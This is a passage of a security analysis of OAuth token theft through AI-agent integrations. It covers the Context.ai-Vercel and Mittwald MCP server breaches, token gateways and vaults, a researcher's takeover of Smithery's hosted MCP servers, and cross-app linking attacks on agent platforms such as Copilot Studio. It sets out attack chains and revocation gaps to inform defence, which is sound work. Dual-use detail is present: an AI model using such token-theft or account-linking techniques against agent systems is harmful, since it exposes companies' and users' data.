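Attackers may have used secrets from the Drift thefts to carry out another large theft. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025 attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce systems, and used them in the same way. TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters claims to have used secrets stolen through Drift and reached another 285 Salesforce systems. The group had a reason to exaggerate, but if its claim is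 true, revoking Drift's tokens in August did not prevent the second theft, because the attackers already had the secrets they needed.

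## Context.ai and the Vercel breach of 2026

In 2026 an attacker got into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, and read some of its customers' secrets. One Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai product with a work account, and the attacker used a token from that sign-up. Vercel itself had never chosen Context.ai as a supplier, whereas Drift's customers had decided to connect Drift to their systems.

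### A grant from one sign-up

In June 2025 Context.ai, a small AI company, released AI Office Suite, in which AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Anyone could sign up without a sales contract. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these connections ran through another company's service but doesn't name the company.

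The Vercel employee signed up with a company Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Google recorded the grant, and Context.ai received a token for an account in Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai points out that Vercel wasn't its customer and that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed the grant. Those settings may have been Google's defaults, which let users give any third-party app access to their Google data, according to Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*.

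Companies usually check a supplier's security when they buy something, but nobody at Vercel had bought anything from Context.ai. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap". Push Security (2026), which sells tools for finding such connections, thinks the employee probably signed up for a trial and forgot about it.

A grant from one employee covers only what that employee can reach, but Push notes that this includes shared drives and calendars, and documents that colleagues have shared. Neither company has published the scopes. SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) infers from the product's purpose that the product needed access to Google's file storage and document editors. Citing press reports, it adds that the product could also read mail, calendars and the staff directory.

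### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Vercel (2026) described the attack in a security bulletin first published on 19 April and last updated on 16 October, when it closed the incident. Context.ai also published its statement on 19 April. Neither company explains how the attacker first got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock, which sells data about computers infected with password-stealing malware, gives the usual explanation in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026).

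| Link in the chain | Date | Source | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware steals a Context.ai employee's logins | February 2026 | Hudson Rock | Its role in the break-in is an inference |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS systems | Stopped in March 2026 | *Security Update* | Confirmed |
| The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | Before Context.ai shut those systems down | *Security Update* | "Likely", though the statement later treats it as fact |
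| The intruder enters a Vercel employee's Google account | Not published | Vercel, *Security Update* | Vercel confirms the takeover; Context.ai says a stolen token "appears" to have been the means |
| The intruder enters the employee's Vercel account, then internal systems | Not published | Vercel | Confirmed, but without the method |
| The intruder reads customers' variables not marked sensitive | Not published | Vercel | Confirmed |

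Hudson Rock's evidence for the first link is plausible but circumstantial. Its database contained logins for Google Workspace and Supabase, a database service, among others taken from the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. That computer was the only infected one at Context.ai that Hudson Rock had on record, and it was infected about a month before the break-in. But the attacker could have used a login that Hudson Rock never saw. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but the statement doesn't mention malware.

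Hudson Rock also suggests that the infected employee's access to Context.ai's own projects on Vercel helped the attacker move into Vercel, though a customer's login would normally open only that customer's projects. Context.ai and Vercel describe a different route, through the Vercel employee's Google account.

The attacker's move from Google to Vercel is the least explained step of the breach. A token for Google data can't be used to log in to Vercel, so the attacker needed something more. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker could have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool. Vercel declined to answer CyberScoop's questions. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Vercel and Context.ai each put some of the blame on the other.

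The attacker could then read environment variables, where developers often put API keys and database passwords. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody could read its value back. Vercel encrypted the other variables too, but its systems could decrypt them, and the attacker exploited this. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker read any sensitive variables, according to The Hacker News (2026).

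At the time, Vercel didn't treat a new variable as sensitive unless the developer changed the setting. It has since reversed that default. Vercel initially identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of others, but it hasn't published a count.

Some early accounts of the attack were badly wrong. Trend Micro first dated the original compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April it changed the date to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its claim that the breach exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform. The corrected version still lists March 2026 as the confirmed date when the attacker entered the Google account. But in *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026*, updated in September, Choda (2026) notes that the exact dates remain unpublished.

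The attacker's identity is also uncertain. A seller using the name ShinyHunters offered Vercel data for $2 million, but a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had greatly accelerated the attack, because the intruders moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. That is weak evidence of AI use on its own, since skilled people with scripts can also move quickly.

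### Containment in March

When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and told one customer it believed was affected. It also closed the AWS environment and retired AI Office Suite, which shut down the whole tool server and every agent in the product. But Google had issued the tokens, and the shutdown didn't change Google's record of the grants.

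Arcade (2026), which sells a competing way of managing agents' credentials, says Context.ai stored long-lived refresh tokens, which could have let the attacker keep renewing access after the servers were gone. Context.ai describes the stored credentials only as "OAuth tokens".

Context.ai says it learned about the stolen tokens only in April, from Vercel and its own further investigation. It stresses that the theft happened before the shutdown. Revoking the tokens in March might still have protected Vercel, but neither company says when the attacker used the employee's token. If the attacker was already inside Vercel when Context.ai discovered the break-in, revocation would have come too late to prevent entry, though it could have cut off access to the employee's Google data.

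The best outside clue to the timing is a post, reported by Trend Micro, in which a Vercel customer said OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked API key that existed only on Vercel. If so, the attacker may have had customers' keys at least nine days before Vercel announced the breach. But this is one person's report, and it doesn't show when the attacker entered Vercel.

Even without proof of theft, Context.ai could have revoked every token in March as a precaution, with little disruption. Salesloft had to weigh revocation against the work it would interrupt, but Context.ai was closing the product, so its users no longer needed the connections. It could have sent Google a revocation request for each token or deleted the application's registration. Sending individual requests may have become harder after the shutdown, because a standard revocation request has to include the token.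 If Context.ai had destroyed its only copies, it could no longer have revoked the tokens individually, but the thief would still have had them.

### When the tokens stopped working

Neither company has said publicly when the stolen tokens stopped working. Vercel's bulletin doesn't say when it revoked the employee's grant, and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention revoking tokens. Push Security writes that neither company had revoked the access before the attack.

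The earliest relevant event was on 27 March, when Context.ai's Chrome extension disappeared from Google's store. The Hacker News, citing Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, says Google removed it. Push thinks Context.ai might have asked for the removal because it had retired the product. Either way, removing an extension from the store stops new installations but doesn't cancel permissions users have already given.

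The OAuth application itself also went offline, possibly later, but it is unclear exactly when. Arcade's analysis, which describes the situation as of 21 April, states that the application was taken down after the incident but doesn't specify when or by whom. According to SlashID, Google deleted "the account" after the extension's removal. *Vercel × Context.ai Breach, What to Check, What to Rotate* (NewMaxx, 2026) attributes the same information to Blasco but refers to "the underlying account".

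If that account owned the application's registration, Google probably disabled the application between 27 March and 23 April, the date of NewMaxx's last update to the article. These reports are second-hand, and the date range is too wide to show whether the tokens still worked when Vercel disclosed the breach. Context.ai could also have disabled the application earlier, as part of the "associated resources" it says it closed in March.

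Four parties could have ended the access sooner:

- The employee could have removed Context.ai from the list of connected apps in their Google account.
- Vercel's Workspace administrators could have revoked the grant.
- Context.ai could have revoked the tokens or deleted the application.
- Google could have disabled the application for everyone, as it seems to have done eventually.

Changing the employee's password might not have cancelled the token. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels tokens only for certain products, such as mail. A token with access to Gmail should have stopped working, but one that covered only files might have remained valid.

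None of these actions would have protected the secrets the attacker had already read. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their Vercel accounts, wouldn't cancel the keys stored in them. As with the API keys in Cloudflare's stolen support tickets, each customer had to replace its keys with the services that issued them. NewMaxx says that a changed variable on Vercel applies only to new deployments, so customers also had to redeploy their applications. Otherwise, a running website would keep using the old key and break once the issuer cancelled it.

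### What an administrator could have seen or limited

Google Workspace shows administrators a list of the third-party apps that have accessed the organisation's data. Google says an app's details typically appear there 24 to 48 hours after a user authorises it. According to TechRepublic, the list can show each app's name, its number of users, the services it requested, and whether Google has verified it. Vercel's administrators should therefore have been able to find Context.ai within two days of the sign-up.

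To find it, someone would still have had to look and recognise one unfamiliar app as a problem. Push sees an average of 17 AI integrations per organisation in Microsoft and Google accounts alone. The inventory also can't show how well a supplier protects its tokens, so Context.ai would have looked the same before and after its break-in.

A separate audit log shows when each user authorized an app. Trend Micro notes that many Workspace subscriptions keep these logs for only six months by default. AI Office Suite had been available for about ten months when Vercel disclosed the breach, so if the employee was an early user, the log entry for the original grant might already have expired.

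Administrators can also restrict apps in advance. Google offers four settings for an app: Trusted, Limited, Specific Google data and Blocked. The default for apps that nobody has configured matters more. An administrator can limit these apps to basic sign-in or block them entirely, and users can then request access for an administrator to review. Push argues that requiring approval would have prevented the Vercel breach. It would at least have made an administrator look at the request before Context.ai got a token.

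A guide from Secureframe, a compliance-software company, shows how to set up such an allowlist. The administrator finds Secureframe's app by its client ID, marks it as Trusted for the whole organisation, and then restricts all unconfigured apps. The Trusted setting in this example permits access to every Google service, so the allowlist restricts which apps can connect much more than it restricts what those apps can do.

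For narrower control, an administrator can restrict a single service, such as Gmail, so that only trusted apps can reach it, even if a user tries to give another app permission. A company could then let staff try document tools without giving those tools access to their mail. In the Vercel case, this might have left the attacker with files but no messages, although files can also contain passwords.

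Blocking an app after a breach may not end all of its access. NewMaxx warns that blocking doesn't automatically cancel existing tokens, so the administrator must also revoke each affected user's grant. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out that one app may have several client IDs, and the administrator has to block them all. Vercel published one client ID for Context.ai's application. The Hacker News later reported a second, embedded in the Chrome extension, which gave read access to users' Google Drive files. An administrator who searched only for the ID in Vercel's bulletin could have missed the second.

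## The Mittwald MCP server breach of October 2026

Mittwald is a German web-hosting company whose customers are mostly agencies that run websites for their own clients. In October 2026 an attacker read tokens from its MCP server, and Mittwald later counted 56 compromised customer projects. Mittwald ran both the MCP server and the upstream service behind it, so it could cancel every stolen token itself. Salesloft and Context.ai, by contrast, held tokens that other companies had issued.

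### What the server did

Customers manage their websites and hosting in mStudio, Mittwald's control panel. The MCP server let them connect an AI assistant, such as Claude, ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and ask it to do tasks such as creating a project or setting up a database. Mittwald's description of the code lists 116 tools.

The server had the proxy design that caused trouble at Square, and a program called the OAuth bridge acted as the proxy.

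According to Mittwald's setup guide, access tokens from the bridge lasted about an hour, and long-lived refresh tokens could renew them. Customers who didn't want to log in through a browser could create an API token in mStudio and paste it into their assistant's settings. These tokens were also long-lived, and customers had to replace them by hand.

### From the first test to the restart

Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on 7 November. *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarise the timeline and the company's FAQ. Cornelißen also covers later events, up to 13 November.

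| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, behaves like an ordinary customer and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
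| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, and closes mStudio logins and SSH access |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects, and further scans find no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH reopen |
| Night of 11–12 November | Attackers exploit a flaw in Mittwald's company website |
| 13 November | mStudio, SSH and the website are back; the MCP server is still offline |

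The attacker went unnoticed for eight days after exploiting the flaw. The first test came on the evening when web hosts were rushing to fix PHP2Shell, a critical vulnerability in the programming language PHP. Mittwald says the attacker disguised the preparations as normal use. That is fairly easy when anyone can open an account and try things out.

### The evidence for an AI attacker

Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools because the company's logs show that "in some cases, only seconds passed between steps" that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald gave no other evidence. The company didn't immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from conventional scripts.

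A script would explain the timing just as well. The attacker first tested the flaw six days before exploiting it, which left plenty of time to write one. Better evidence would be a log in which the attacker hit an unexpected error and sent a sensible new request within seconds, since a simple script can't do that.

The claim is plausible. CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2026), a news digest from Austria's computer emergency team, cites a Microsoft report published the day after Mittwald discovered the breach. Microsoft had seen attackers use ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking framework, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. This shows that such attackers exist, but not that one of them broke into Mittwald. As Cornelißen points out, customers have to take the same steps either way.

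### What one token opened

Mittwald says the attacker read session tokens but no passwords. A service issues a session token after a user logs in, so the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. Each stolen token gave its owner's rights in mStudio, including the right to open every project the owner could access.

As in the Drift thefts, the attacker needed no password or second factor. Mittwald advised customers to turn on two-factor authentication, but *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by the Swiss web host Cyberdine Systems, points out that this protects against a different attack, because a token represents a login that has already been completed.

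An agency employee who looks after 30 clients' websites may have all of them under one login, so a single token would give access to all 30. Mittwald hasn't published the number of users whose tokens the attacker read. The attacker could have reached the 56 projects with a handful of tokens, and the stolen tokens may also have given access to other projects that the attacker never entered.

Mittwald found traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes from some projects, according to Cyberdine Systems. Mittwald said it would tell the affected customers individually, and it found no sign that anyone had published their data. A website's files often include its database password and keys for outside services such as payment or email.

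### Agent-facing, upstream or both

Mittwald hasn't said whether its "session tokens" were the agent-facing tokens that assistants presented to the MCP server, the upstream tokens that the server presented to Mittwald's systems, or both. The tokens gave access to mStudio, which suggests that the attacker had upstream tokens or could get them.

The design may have made the agent-facing token hard to separate from the customer's Mittwald token. In early 2026, Mittwald wrote in its description of the code that the bridge copied the customer's token "verbatim" into the signed token it gave the assistant. A signature prevents anyone from changing a token but doesn't hide its contents. Unless Mittwald also encrypted these tokens, anyone who stole an agent-facing token could have read the customer's token inside it.

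A later version of the description omits that sentence and mentions that the bridge refreshed upstream tokens, so Mittwald may have changed the design before October. For customers who used API tokens, the assistant sent the token to the MCP server, which checked it with Mittwald's API, so the same token was valid for both the server and the API.

The setup guide recommends four read-only scopes for most uses, but the FAQ says a stolen token gave access with the customer's own rights. This makes it harder to tell what kind of token was stolen. Many customers may have approved broader scopes, or the session tokens may have been a different kind of credential from the OAuth tokens in the guide.

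If the attacker had only one-hour access tokens and no refresh tokens, switching off the MCP server would have ended the access within about an hour.

Mittwald told customers who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume that the attacker had compromised their accounts. That date is weak evidence that the attacker read tokens as customers used them, because stealing stored refresh tokens would also have exposed customers who had last connected in September. But the server might not have kept old tokens.

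The flaw is also unknown. Martin says it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. The remembered-consent flaw from the Square case is one candidate, because the bridge used a single client ID, let clients register automatically and had no consent page of its own. But that attack requires each victim to open a malicious link, and the published reports mention no malicious links. A flaw that let the attacker read tokens directly from the server fits those reports better.

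### What each step of the clean-up added

On 4 November Mittwald locked the first of the attacker's accounts. This was the closest equivalent to disabling an agent's identity, and it was about as ineffective, because the attacker had registered other accounts and the stolen tokens belonged to customers whose accounts were still open.

The same day, Mittwald traced the break-in to the MCP server and switched it off. The shutdown closed the flaw, so the attacker couldn't read any more tokens, but it also disconnected every customer's assistant. It didn't cancel the tokens the attacker had already copied.

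According to CERT.at's digest, Mittwald closed the mStudio login and all SSH connections at about 11:34 the next morning. SSH gives command-line access to a server and doesn't depend on the MCP server. The company also blocked its programming interfaces and stopped new accounts and orders, which kept the attacker from registering again. Customers' websites generally stayed online, except those in projects that Mittwald had blocked.

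The lockdown affected every customer, including those who had never connected an assistant, but it let Mittwald examine its systems without first working out which accounts were safe. Closing a login page doesn't necessarily stop someone with a session token, who doesn't need to log in.

Mittwald cut off access through the tokens by revoking all of them, so it didn't have to determine which ones the attacker had read. It hasn't published the time of the revocation, but Cyberdine Systems reported on 6 November that the tokens were already invalid. The main inconvenience for customers was having to log in again.

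Mittwald also blocked API keys, which are separate credentials, as a precaution. Someone who gets into mStudio with a stolen token might be able to create a new API key that would keep working after the token stopped. Mittwald hasn't said whether the attacker did this.

Mittwald asked customers who had used the MCP server to change their passwords, even though the attacker had read none, and to check every project for API keys, project tokens and SSH keys they didn't recognise. It drew particular attention to SSH users that the customer hadn't created. An SSH user has its own key or password, so one that the attacker had added would still work after Mittwald's revocations. Customers can also judge better than Mittwald whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a freelancer or an intruder.

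Mittwald reopened SSH on 7 November, probably before many customers had finished checking their projects. By then it had examined the 56 compromised projects itself and scanned repeatedly for others, and it kept some websites blocked. The risk of reopening was therefore mostly in projects where the attacker had left no trace that Mittwald could find.

Finally, customers had to replace any credentials stored in their projects for other services, such as databases, mail accounts and outside APIs. Mittwald couldn't revoke these, just as Cloudflare couldn't revoke other companies' keys in its stolen support tickets. Agencies also had to warn everyone else who used the projects, and Mittwald gave them template messages for their clients.

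| Step | What it added | What could still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the attacker's first account | Ended the attacker's own access through that account | The attacker's other accounts, customers' stolen tokens |
| Switch off the MCP server | Closed the flaw and disconnected all assistants | Tokens already copied |
| Close logins, SSH and APIs | Blocked most other ways in while Mittwald investigated | Possibly sessions that were already open |
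| Revoke all tokens | Made the stolen tokens useless | API keys, SSH users |
| Block API keys | Covered keys the attacker might have copied or created | SSH users, other companies' credentials |
| Customers check their SSH users and keys | Removed access that only the customer could recognise as foreign | Other companies' credentials |
| Customers replace third-party credentials | Covered secrets stored in the projects | Any credential a customer missed |

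A cautious customer might have disconnected the assistant before the breach. Mittwald's setup guide says that removing the MCP server from an assistant's settings revokes access "immediately". This stops the assistant, but a thief with a copy of the token could still use it. The description of the code gives the better advice to revoke access in mStudio.

### The attack on the website

On the night of 11–12 November, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again closed mStudio, the customer centre and all SSH access. It said the attackers hadn't taken over or defaced the site, and it found no sign that they had reached internal systems. Hosted websites and mailboxes kept running.

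Cornelißen, following Mittwald's status page, describes this as a second attack by the same attackers, but gives no evidence linking the two attacks. The published accounts don't suggest that the attackers used a stolen token this time. If they needed only the website flaw, revoking every token the week before could not have stopped them.

Mittwald had promised to publish a detailed report on the first attack in the week of 9 November, but had not published it when Cornelißen's article came out on 13 November. By then, Mittwald had also announced a post-mortem on the second attack.

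For now, Mittwald refers customers to its command-line tool instead of the MCP server. A coding assistant that can run commands could also use this tool, with a credential stored on the customer's computer. That computer may be less secure than a professionally run server, but an attacker who broke into it would get one customer's credentials, not those of everyone who had connected an assistant.

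## Gateways and integration platforms that hold tokens for many agents

Mittwald's MCP server gave agents access to one company's service. A gateway connects many agents to many tool servers, so it may store tokens for every service a company uses. This lets an administrator look up an agent's access in one place, but a thief who breaks into the gateway could steal all the tokens it holds.

### How a call passes through a gateway

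*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in use at a company it doesn't name, though Kumar, Wang and Manoharan include two people with PayPal email addresses. They built the gateway because internal MCP servers had multiplied with no common way to control access. Some servers had no authentication because they were "internal only", others shared one API key among all callers, and a few used full OAuth. When an employee left, someone had to ask each team to remove that person's access.

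Kumar and colleagues attribute this to MCP, which they say leaves authentication entirely to developers. That was true only of the 2024 version. Later versions added authentication rules, but these are optional, so teams can still skip them.

Suppose the sales manager's company puts such a gateway in front of its contracts tool server:

1. The manager opens the agent and logs in through the company's login system. On a machine with no browser, the manager can approve the login from another device.
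2. The gateway stores the resulting token and gives the agent's software a session handle, a reference that means nothing outside the gateway.
3. The agent calls "search contracts" and sends the handle. The gateway looks up the stored token, refreshes it if it has expired, and checks that the manager's role allows use of this tool.
4. The gateway selects an upstream credential. If the customer database supports OAuth, this is a token in the manager's name, which the gateway gets through a second login or through token exchange.
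5. The gateway logs the call and forwards it. The tool server checks the gateway's token with a shared software library, and the database decides which contracts the manager may see.

An unattended job logs in with a service account's name and password. OAuth 2.1 drops this login method, but the company still uses it for machines. If the upstream service needs an API key, an engineer stores the key in the gateway beforehand and the gateway attaches it to the forwarded call, so the agent never has the key.

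The gateway does not issue tokens in a person's name to unattended jobs. The job that looks for expiring contracts at 2 a.m. would therefore need a service account, because it couldn't rely on the manager's old consent. The job would then keep running even if the manager's account were disabled, so the company would have to keep track of who is responsible for it.

A company may reach some upstream services only through a service account. When a person needs one of these services, the gateway identifies the person, checks that they may use the account, and only then attaches the account's credential. It logs both the person's name and the account's. Kumar and colleagues call the permission check crucial because without it, anyone who could reach the tool would get all of the service account's privileges.

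The check wouldn't stop the junior employee in the earlier example, who is allowed to see only one region's contracts, from searching contracts nationwide. The gateway checks whether a person may use a tool, and relies on the upstream service to control access to individual records. But the database receives only the service account's identity, so the search succeeds if the employee is entitled to use that account. To prevent this, the company would need a separate account for each region or a further check in the tool server.

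### One log and one switch

Kumar and colleagues give only one deployment figure, "dozens" of MCP servers. They don't report how many people or agents use the gateway, how much delay it adds or how often it fails. Their best practical evidence is a security review of what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. One query of the gateway's log provided this information, which they say was impossible to get when each server kept its own records. This account comes from the team that built the system, but the benefit is believable.

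The paper gives less support for its claim that offboarding is easier. A table comparing the gateway with separate servers lists "central revoke" as an advantage, but the paper doesn't explain which tokens this revokes. If the administrator disables the manager's agent at 10:05, the gateway can reject the session handle on the next call if it checks with the login system or deletes the session. But the gateway caches tokens and limits how often it asks the login system, which could delay the rejection, as with token introspection. The manager's upstream refresh token would still be in the gateway's store and valid at the database vendor.

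A gateway can send the standard revocation request for each upstream token it obtained, because it is the OAuth client for those tokens. Its records also link tokens to users. A company would still have to program the gateway to send the requests, but with dozens of separate servers, each team would have to write that code. The company would also have to replace any API keys by hand.

The switch also covers only the calls that go through the gateway. If a tool server still accepts direct connections, an agent can reach it even after the gateway has cut that agent off. Kumar and colleagues found it harder to talk other teams out of building their own authentication than to deal with the technical standards.

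### What a token vault keeps

A company can also buy token storage separately. Auth0, a login service owned by Okta, sells a token vault that developers can add to their own agents. Auth0's *Token Vault* gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google Calendar.

The user approves the connection on Google's consent page, and Auth0 stores Google's access and refresh tokens. When the agent's application needs the calendar, it sends Auth0 a token that Auth0 issued to it and gets a Google access token in return. If the stored access token has expired, Auth0 first uses the refresh token to get a new one, as Auth0's *Call APIs with Token Vault* explains.

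The application therefore receives the upstream access token but never the upstream refresh token. It uses the access token to call Google directly, so an attacker who broke into the application could copy the token and use it until it expired. Whether the language model sees the token depends on how the developer wrote the application.

The application's own Auth0 token also needs protection, because it gives access to the vault. Many login systems replace a refresh token every time a client uses it, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Developers have to turn this feature off for an application that exchanges Auth0 refresh tokens at the vault. Auth0 suggests using DPoP to tie the tokens to a cryptographic key instead, but leaves this optional.

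Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar vault as part of its AgentCore service. In *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity*, AWS promises that agents never have direct access to refresh tokens or other long-term secrets. The agent's code does get an access token from the call described in AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* says the vault also stores static API keys, which AWS's development kit retrieves for agents. The promise is harder to keep for these keys because they have no short-lived version, so an agent whose code receives one has a long-term secret.

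### What deletion does to the stored token

According to Auth0's *Connected Accounts for Token Vault*, deleting a connection removes its access and refresh tokens from the vault but doesn't automatically revoke them at the external service. Anyone with a copy of the refresh token could still use it to get new access tokens.

Auth0 documents what happens when a connection is deleted or a token goes unused. The table's entries for deleting an agent or a user are inferences from how Auth0 stores tokens under the user's profile.

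| Event | Token in the vault | Token at the upstream service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone deletes the connection | Auth0 removes it | Still valid |
| Someone deletes the agent's application | Probably stays, because it belongs to the user's profile | Still valid |
| Someone deletes the user | Probably disappears with the profile | Probably still valid |
| No application requests it for over a year | Auth0 removes it | Depends on the upstream service's own expiry rules |

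Auth0 tells customers to revoke the tokens manually at the external service "if they have been shared or copied elsewhere". It is safer to revoke them after every break-in, because a customer usually can't tell whether a thief has copied them.

A company that deletes the tokens in its vault before revoking them may have none left to include in the revocation requests. In that situation, the user or their company's administrator would have to withdraw the grant on the upstream service's settings page. Context.ai may have had this problem after its shutdown.

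AWS's vault is more restrictive, releasing a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it, according to AWS's *Identity terminology*. The company's other agents should therefore be unable to use a deleted agent's tokens. The deletion request described in AWS's *DeleteWorkloadIdentity* takes only the agent's name and returns an empty response, so an administrator gets no report on what happened to the stored tokens.

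A vault also does little to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) scores eight threats to agents' credentials before and after adding a vault, and three remain at or near the high-priority threshold with the vault in place. The scores are expert judgements, and the accompanying tests were small. The study recommends checking every request outside the model, and testing revocation and offboarding before relying on them.

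### The case for holding tokens centrally

Supporters argue that gateways and integration platforms give a company one place to check, log and cut off an agent's access. AWS adds that developers no longer have to put secrets in an agent's code or settings, and that its vault checks each request separately, even those from inside the same trusted system.

Some products already offer a way to revoke access broadly. With a single request to Descope, a login company, an administrator can revoke one user's grant to a specific agent, or the grants to all of that user's agents across every MCP server (*Revoke agentic identities*). Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has a command that revokes every refresh token its gateway has issued to a named client, which forces everyone who uses that client to log in again (*rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens*, 2026). Both products' descriptions cover agent-facing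 access, and neither mentions upstream tokens.

A gateway also makes it easier to restrict which internet addresses can use a token, the measure that protected Okta from the Drift thieves. If all of a company's agents reach upstream services through one gateway, each service only has to approve that gateway's addresses. At services that support the restriction, a token copied from the gateway would then not work from a thief's own machine.

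Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of MCP servers, and writes that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) independently reached the same answer. For the NSA, this goes too far. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published on 20 May, recommends several things that a gateway makes easier:

- logging every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved
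- sending those logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring
- keeping an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, and scanning the network for unauthorised servers
- passing outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods

None of this requires a gateway that stores tokens. A filtering proxy can block connections to unapproved services without holding any service's credentials. The NSA also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are at an early stage and that organisations should use them with caution, especially for sensitive data. It prefers local MCP servers for private data and wants tools for sensitive data kept apart from public ones, which fits poorly with keeping all tokens in one store.

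On revocation, the guidance mostly points out that MCP leaves the matter open.

A company can check and log calls at a gateway while each tool server keeps its own upstream tokens. Holding the tokens centrally also lets the company find and revoke them in one place, but the extra risk is hard to justify if nobody has built the revocation step.

### One break-in at Smithery

Smithery builds and hosts MCP servers from code that developers supply. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes in *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* how its researchers got control of all these servers in June 2025.

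Each developer's settings file specified the folder Smithery should build the server from. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the developer's code. The researchers entered the folder above their code, and Smithery copied the home directory of its build account into their build. Their build instructions then sent them the contents.

One of the files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud provider on which Smithery ran its customers' servers. Smithery needed the token only for storing server images, but it also gave control of the machines. The researchers used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and to run a command with full administrator privileges on one of them.

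The researchers then recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found an API key for Brave, a search service, in one of the requests. A thief could therefore have taken the key without breaking into a token store. GitGuardian estimates that the same method could have exposed the secrets of thousands of customers. The researchers demonstrated the method on only one server, but it wasn't specific to that server.

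GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the Fly.io token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. If an attacker had exploited it before then, replacing the Fly.io token would have ended their access to the servers, but any API keys they had already recorded would have kept working until the customers replaced them. GitGuardian notes that most of these servers used static keys instead of OAuth, which gives an attacker more time to use stolen credentials.

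Spreading the same credentials over thousands of separately run servers would have limited what one break-in could expose, but it would also have left thousands of developers responsible for securing them. Many remote MCP servers don't check their callers at all. For a company choosing between one well-run gateway and dozens of internal servers of uneven quality, the gateway is probably safer. The case for a gateway is weaker when a supplier pools many companies' tokens, because each customer takes on the risk created by all the others and can't inspect the supplier's systems.

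### Accounts linked to the wrong person or application

A central token store can also fail without a break-in if it saves a token under the wrong name. The upstream service is unlikely to detect the error because the request looks ordinary and comes from a known platform.

Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, studied integration platforms, which link a user's accounts at many services so that they can work together. The platforms included workflow tools, voice assistants and smart-home systems. Outside developers can add their own applications to such a platform, and a malicious one can steal access to the others. Suppose an attacker adds a weather application to a platform that also supports Dropbox:

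1. The victim starts linking the weather application. The platform records that this login is for the weather application and sends the browser to the attacker's login page.
2. The attacker's page redirects the browser to Dropbox, using the platform's client ID there.
3. Dropbox recognises the platform. If the victim has approved it before, Dropbox may skip the consent page, and it sends the browser back to the platform with an authorization code.
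4. The platform's record still says "weather application", so the platform sends the Dropbox code to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker starts linking Dropbox to an account of their own on the platform and submits the stolen code. The platform exchanges it for a token and stores the victim's Dropbox access under the attacker's name.

This is close to the mix-up attack that MCP's issuer check addresses. Of the 18 platforms the researchers tested, 11 were vulnerable to it. Another five were vulnerable to the reverse attack, in which the platform links the victim to the attacker's account at a service, so the victim's information ends up there. In nine of the 16 affected platforms, one click was enough for the attack to succeed. They included Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa and Google Home.

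The linked services could not protect themselves, according to Luo and colleagues, because the mistake happened inside the platform. The platform can fix this by giving each application its own redirect address and checking that the code comes back to the right one. The researchers worked with the affected companies to implement fixes.

In a 2025 Black Hat talk, they reported 16 more cases in token managers built for AI agents, this time counting individual flaws rather than platforms. Six were versions of the Dropbox attack in different agents. For example, a company could restrict its Microsoft Copilot Studio agent to its own staff, but an attacker could build a separate agent on the same platform, get an employee to click one link, and then log in to the company's agent as that employee. Three others were the same shared-client-ID flaw seen with Square.

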